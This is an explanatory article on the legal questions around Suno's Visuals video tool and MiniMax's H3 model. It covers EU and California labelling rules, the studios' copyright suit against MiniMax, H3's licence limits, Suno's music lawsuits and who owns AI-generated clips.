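Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to new AI generators since 2 August 2026. It requires their providers to mark synthetic sound, images and video in a form that software can detect. The marking must be effective, reliable and robust as far as technically feasible. Providers that break the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

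In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators on the market before 2 August 2026 until February 2027 to comply with the marking rule. A tool launched in November 2026 would not qualify for the extra time. Suno's watermark could satisfy the rule, but that is hard to judge without knowing how well it works.

The Act separately requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Deepfakes are realistic content that resembles real people, places or events and could mislead viewers. If the work is clearly artistic or fictional, the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil it, such as a note in the credits. The rule doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, so a birthday video for a friend would normally be exempt. A band that used a realistic double of a real person to promote a single would normally have to disclose it.

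California's AI Transparency Act could make Suno's mark easier to check. It requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool that detects images, video and audio made by their own systems. Suno's audience is probably large enough for the act to apply. Lawmakers scheduled it to take effect on 2 August 2026, four days before Suno announced its song watermarks.

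YouTube and TikTok also make uploaders responsible for labelling their videos. Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content, such as a real person appearing to say something they didn't. Clearly unrealistic animation is exempt, but YouTube's help page has listed AI-generated music as an example of content that needs disclosure, so a cartoon made in Visuals may still need a label because of its song.

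TikTok requires a label on AI-generated content that contains realistic images, sound or video. It also prohibits AI-generated content that shows private people without their permission, even with a label. TikTok can add labels automatically when it finds Content Credentials, but it may not be able to read Suno's watermark. Anyone posting a realistic clip from Visuals should switch on the AI label themselves.

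## Copyright, licences and ownership

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery were already suing MiniMax over Hailuo, its earlier service for making images and videos, when MiniMax released H3. The lawsuit led MiniMax to restrict H3's licence in the United States, where Suno is based.

### The studios' case against MiniMax

The studios sued in a federal court in California on 16 September 2025. Disney's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) alleges that MiniMax copied the studios' films and programmes to train Hailuo, and that the service copies their characters again whenever it generates them. For example, a subscriber who asked for Darth Vader received a downloadable video of him with Hailuo's branding.

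The studios' main claim is that MiniMax infringed copyright directly by making the copies itself. They also argue that, even if the court decides that subscribers made the copies by writing the prompts, MiniMax is still responsible because it controlled the service, profited from the copying and encouraged it. They point to advertisements for Hailuo that showed the Joker, Spider-Man and a Minion. They also say that MiniMax already blocked violence and nudity, so it could have blocked famous characters.

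The studios want either damages and MiniMax's profits or, if they prefer, up to $150,000 for each work infringed. At that rate, 100 works would cost $15 million, about 13 per cent of the $116.6 million in revenue MiniMax reported for the first half of 2026. They also want a court order to stop the copying.

MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists no material contingent liabilities, which are possible costs that depend on a future event such as a court judgment. MiniMax may consider a large payout unlikely, or the statement may cover only the parent company and not the Shanghai and Singapore businesses that the studios are suing.

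MiniMax asked the court to dismiss the case. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the defendants argued that they were outside the court's jurisdiction, that the studios hadn't shown they owned copyright in the characters separately from the films, and that the theory of infringement was inadequate.

MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble push for dismissal of studios' US copyright case* (2026) reports that the companies said in their defence that the studios had identified no copying or model development in the United States. US copyright law generally doesn't cover copying done entirely abroad. The companies also said that users, not the company, choose what each video contains.

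### The ruling of May 2026

Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case on Friday 22 May 2026 (date inferred from Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances*, 2026). He found that MiniMax's application to register its name as a US trademark was enough to establish jurisdiction at this stage. He also accepted that copyright can cover a sufficiently distinctive character as well as the film it appears in.

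On copying, Blumenfeld relied partly on sample images that the studios' lawyers had generated with Hailuo. His order includes an example with the Star Wars robots R2-D2 and C-3PO, according to *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. MiniMax's advertisements were enough for the secondary claim to continue, because they could show that the company encouraged infringement.

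At this stage of the case, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling does not establish that MiniMax broke the law. MiniMax can still dispute the facts and argue fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission.

AI developers commonly argue that training is fair use because a model learns from works to make something different. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* explains why this argument may be harder to make in the studios' cases. Judges who accepted it for text models were considering outputs that didn't resemble the training material, whereas the studios can point to outputs that show recognisable characters.

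The secondary claim could also become harder to win. In March 2026, the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement. Midjourney, an AI image company that the same studios are suing, wants to use that decision to narrow the case against it. The studios reply that companies that intentionally promote infringement can still be liable, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If they are right, MiniMax's advertisements will be very important to the secondary claim.

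According to Atlas Cloud's *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License*, the MiniMax case has moved to discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. MiniMax described the case as ongoing in August 2026. Hans, writing in November, mentions no ruling after the one in May.

### Whether the case reaches H3 or Suno

The studios filed their complaint about ten months before H3's release, so it doesn't mention the model. But they want the court to restrict Hailuo and to stop MiniMax from copying their works in general, so a broad order could affect H3 if it generates the same characters.

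H3 seems able to generate protected characters. VN.ai, a startup that checks AI models for copyright problems, tested 15 models, including H3. All of them produced protected characters at least once even when the prompt didn't name them, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian report on the test. When H3 started from a picture, 55 per cent of its results broke VN.ai's "brand safety" standards, for example by putting a character in a violent scene. VN.ai has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and it tested H3 without Suno's changes and filters.

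Suno is not a named defendant. The studios are asking for an order covering "all persons acting in concert or participation with MiniMax", but simply using H3 under licence probably wouldn't put Suno in that group. To recover damages from Suno, the studios would have to add it to the case or sue it separately.

Suno would have some better arguments than MiniMax against a claim that it encourages infringement. Brody presents Visuals as a tool for original work, and its filters are meant to block the characters that MiniMax allegedly used in advertisements.

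But one form of secondary liability depends on whether a company can control the infringement and profits directly from it. Suno checks every clip before the user sees it and charges for making clips. Its filters reduce the number of infringing clips, but they could also help the studios show that Suno has control.

The training claim might also matter to Suno. Disney and the other studios allege that training left copies of their works in Hailuo. If a court decided that a model's weights count as copies, any company that stored the weights of a model trained on the studios' films could face a claim, regardless of what its filters blocked. Blumenfeld's May ruling doesn't settle this question.

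### What the H3 licence allows

MiniMax published H3's weights under its own Community License. The licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States, according to the definition Shinku copied into *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page. A US company therefore can't rely on the licence, although anyone can download the files.

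The restriction also applies to videos made with the weights. In its clause-by-clause review of the licence, Atlas Cloud quotes a ban on using or displaying H3's outputs outside the permitted territory. Suno would not avoid the restriction by running the model in Singapore if it then showed the clips to users in Chicago or Berlin.

The licence has other conditions that would affect Suno:

- A company whose commercial products bring in more than $20 million a year needs written authorization from MiniMax. Suno's recurring revenue is at least 15 times that.
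- A commercial product must display the name "MiniMax H3" prominently in its interface.
- The company must build and regularly review safeguards against abuse, and provide a way to report problems.
- The company is responsible for the outputs and must defend MiniMax against claims that arise from its use of the model.

MiniMax says the restrictions are temporary. Its *Q&A About License* attributes the US exclusion to the studios' lawsuit, and the European and South Korean exclusions to changing rules on AI video. The company argues that it can enforce safeguards on its own servers but loses that control once other people download the weights. It therefore offers H3 worldwide through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to MiniMax's servers.

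This frustrated developers in the same discussion. One asked why MiniMax had promoted H3 so heavily as an open-weight model when many in its audience couldn't legally use it. Another pointed out that the restriction would mainly stop companies, because nothing prevents an individual from downloading the files.

### How Suno could have permission

Suno may still be using H3 lawfully despite the exclusion, because companies in excluded countries can apply to MiniMax for a separate licence if they promise suitable safeguards. The licence may be quite easy to get, since a MiniMax representative told one developer that applicants would receive access automatically.

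Suno has not announced such an agreement. Brody's post doesn't name MiniMax, and Hans's account of Suno's FAQ mentions H3 but no licence. This is only weak evidence that no agreement exists, because companies often keep supply contracts private. A company of Suno's size would also be taking an obvious risk by launching a paid product in the United States without permission.

The strict filters in Visuals don't show that MiniMax imposed any licence conditions. They would be consistent with a licence that requires safeguards, but Suno had its own reasons to add them, including its disputes with musicians and record companies.

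MiniMax also sells licences through Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI. According to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026), these are available worldwide and let customers adapt H3 and sell the videos they make. Customers may not resell the model or run it as a service for others. Visuals is close to being such a service, because Suno's users write their own prompts and pay for each clip. Suno could argue that it sells a music video tool rather than access to H3, but a direct agreement with MiniMax would be safer.

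The route matters if someone sues over a clip.

| Route to H3 | Use in the United States | Copyright claim over a clip |
|---|---|---|
| Community License | No | The licence holder is responsible and must also defend MiniMax |
| MiniMax's API | Yes | MiniMax promises to defend the customer, with conditions |
| Separate licence | Yes, if the contract allows it | Depends on the contract |

According to Atlas Cloud, MiniMax's promise to API customers covers copyright and patents but not trademarks or a person's likeness. It also excludes claims caused by the customer's own data or by combining H3 with something MiniMax didn't supply. Visuals combines H3 with Suno's songs and users' photographs, which could put many claims outside the promise.

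### Suno's disputes over music

The soundtrack raises separate legal questions. Sony Music, Universal Music and Warner Music sued Suno in 2024, accusing it of copying their recordings to train its song models. Warner has since partnered with Suno, but Hans reported in November 2026 that Suno was still in litigation with record companies.

Music publisher Round Hill also filed a copyright suit against Suno in August 2026, Axios reported in September. Singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians then filed a class action accusing Suno of exploiting artists' identities without consent. Suno says the claims have no merit.

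Collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters, have sued Suno in Europe. Germany's GEMA filed its case in January 2025, and Denmark's Koda filed that November. GEMA alleges that Suno generated songs very close to well-known songs GEMA represents. These cases concern songwriters' rights in lyrics and melodies, whereas the record companies mainly rely on their rights in recordings.

The record companies argue that Suno used their work without paying for it and now sells music that competes with theirs. Suno told the US court in 2024 that its training data presumably included their recordings, but argued that this was fair use because the model learns from music to make new songs. It also has a narrower argument about its outputs, which is that the copyright in a recording under US law doesn't prevent someone from making a new recording that merely sounds like it. That argument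 is less useful against a songwriter whose melody or lyrics reappear in a Suno song.

Suno's newer models rely more on material it has permission to use. Brody told Axios that v6 was trained on licensed Warner music and data from Suno's users. Suno is adding music from BMG and from participating artists at Believe and TuneCore. Under the agreements, Suno shares revenue with rights holders, but Brody wouldn't disclose the financial terms. Believe has changed its position since April, when it blocked the distribution of songs made with Suno.

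These licences may not satisfy every critic, because Suno also used technical lessons and information about users' preferences from its earlier models to develop v6. Users can make a clip from any song in their library, including any made before the licences. If one of those older songs copies someone's melody, adding a video doesn't remove the problem.

### Whether the music licences cover video

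None of the terms Suno has made public mention video. Brody told Axios that the deals are about building new products with artists as well as about data. They could therefore extend to video, but his statement is too general to establish that they do.

The music industry normally treats video as a separate use. Someone who wants to put an existing song in a film usually needs a synchronization licence for the words and melody, and another for the recording. A licence to train a song model doesn't automatically include either.

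This may not matter for a wholly new song, because there is no earlier song to license, but it matters much more for remixes. Singer-songwriter Ali Gatie, for example, lets fans change the lyrics and production style of his music on Suno. If a fan turns one of those remixes into a music video, Gatie's original song is still part of it. The fan would need to know whether Gatie's permission covers video and whether they may publish the result outside Suno.

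It is also unclear whether Suno used licensed music to adapt H3. According to Hans, the company hasn't disclosed the model's training data. Permission to use a recording in a song model might not cover training a video model on it.

### Who owns a clip, and who may sell it

Two days after the launch, Hans could not find out from Suno's official pages who owns a video made in Visuals or whether the user may use it commercially. For songs, both depend on the user's plan, but Suno had not said that the same rule applied to videos.

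A Suno Pro subscriber may have permission to sell a song but not know whether they can use its video in an advertisement. Buying Visual credits doesn't settle the question, because credits pay for making the clip and the terms determine what the user may do with it. Anyone planning commercial use would be safer getting a written answer from Suno and saving the terms that apply when they make the clip.

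MiniMax seems unlikely to claim ownership of the clips. Its Community License says MiniMax has no rights in the outputs, and its API terms let customers keep ownership. But neither document determines which rights Suno gives its users. If Suno's agreement with MiniMax restricted commercial use or use in certain countries, Suno would have to include those limits in its own terms.

In its terms, Suno can promise not to claim a clip, or transfer to the user any rights it has, but it can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. A user might therefore be free to sell a video without being able to stop someone else from copying it.

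### Copyright in AI-generated video

US copyright requires a human author. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case in which the applicant had named a machine as the only author of an image. The court didn't decide how much a person must contribute when they use AI as a tool.

In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control over AI-generated output to make them its authors, even if they revise the prompt many times. But copyright can cover human work that remains visible or audible in the output, such as a drawing the user supplied. It can also cover a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material.

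In 2023, the Copyright Office accepted copyright in the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and in the author's selection and arrangement of its words and pictures. It refused to protect the individual pictures, which she had generated with Midjourney.

Some artists think the US Copyright Office gives too little weight to prompting. Jason Allen says he used at least 624 prompts to make an image with Midjourney, and he sued the Office in 2024 after it refused to register the work. He argues that this process involved creative choices like those of other artists. The Office responds that the model still determines how the user's instructions are expressed. Visuals illustrates this by returning two versions for each prompt.

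Suppose a user writes the lyrics to a three-minute song, has Suno generate the music, supplies a photograph of a singer and arranges twelve clips into a video. The Office's approach would probably give these results:

| Part of the video | Who made it | Likely copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | The user | Belongs to the user |
| Melody, voice and instruments | Suno's model | None, unless the user supplied a tune or recording |
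| Photograph | Whoever took it | Belongs to the photographer and covers what remains recognisable |
| Scenery, movement and camera work | H3 Move | None |
| Choice and order of the clips | The user | Covers the arrangement if it is creative enough |

The lyrics are the user's strongest protection. Anyone who reposts the whole video with sound also copies the words, so the user could object even though a model generated the voice and most of the picture. The same would apply to most single clips with singing, though a very short phrase might not qualify for copyright.

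The photograph helps only if the user took it or got the rights from the photographer. Its copyright could cover the singer's pose and the lighting if they remain recognisable in the clip, but not the street that H3 Move generated behind her.

Copyright in the arrangement of the clips offers narrower protection. The arrangement could qualify for copyright if, for example, the user began with the last scene of the story, returned to the same window in every chorus and contrasted a crowded street with an empty one. The case would be weaker if the user only put twelve clips in the order of the verses. Even if the arrangement qualified, someone could take one clip without sound and use it elsewhere, provided it contained nothing from the photograph.

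Users could strengthen their claim to copyright by drawing a character by hand, animating the lettering themselves or changing the clips substantially in other software, all of which add material that a person clearly made. Changing a clip with another prompt adds much less, because the model again determines what the new version looks like.

To register the video in the United States, the user would have to identify the substantial AI-generated parts and exclude them from the claim. American authors generally need to register a work before they can sue over it. Keeping drafts of the lyrics, the original photograph and a record of the editing choices would therefore help.

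A clip can infringe someone else's copyright even when the user who made it contributed too little to own the video. If a user publishes a clip that closely resembles Darth Vader, Disney could object even if the prompt never named him. MiniMax's defence makes this risk more important, because if a court agreed that users choose the content, it might hold them directly responsible for the copying.
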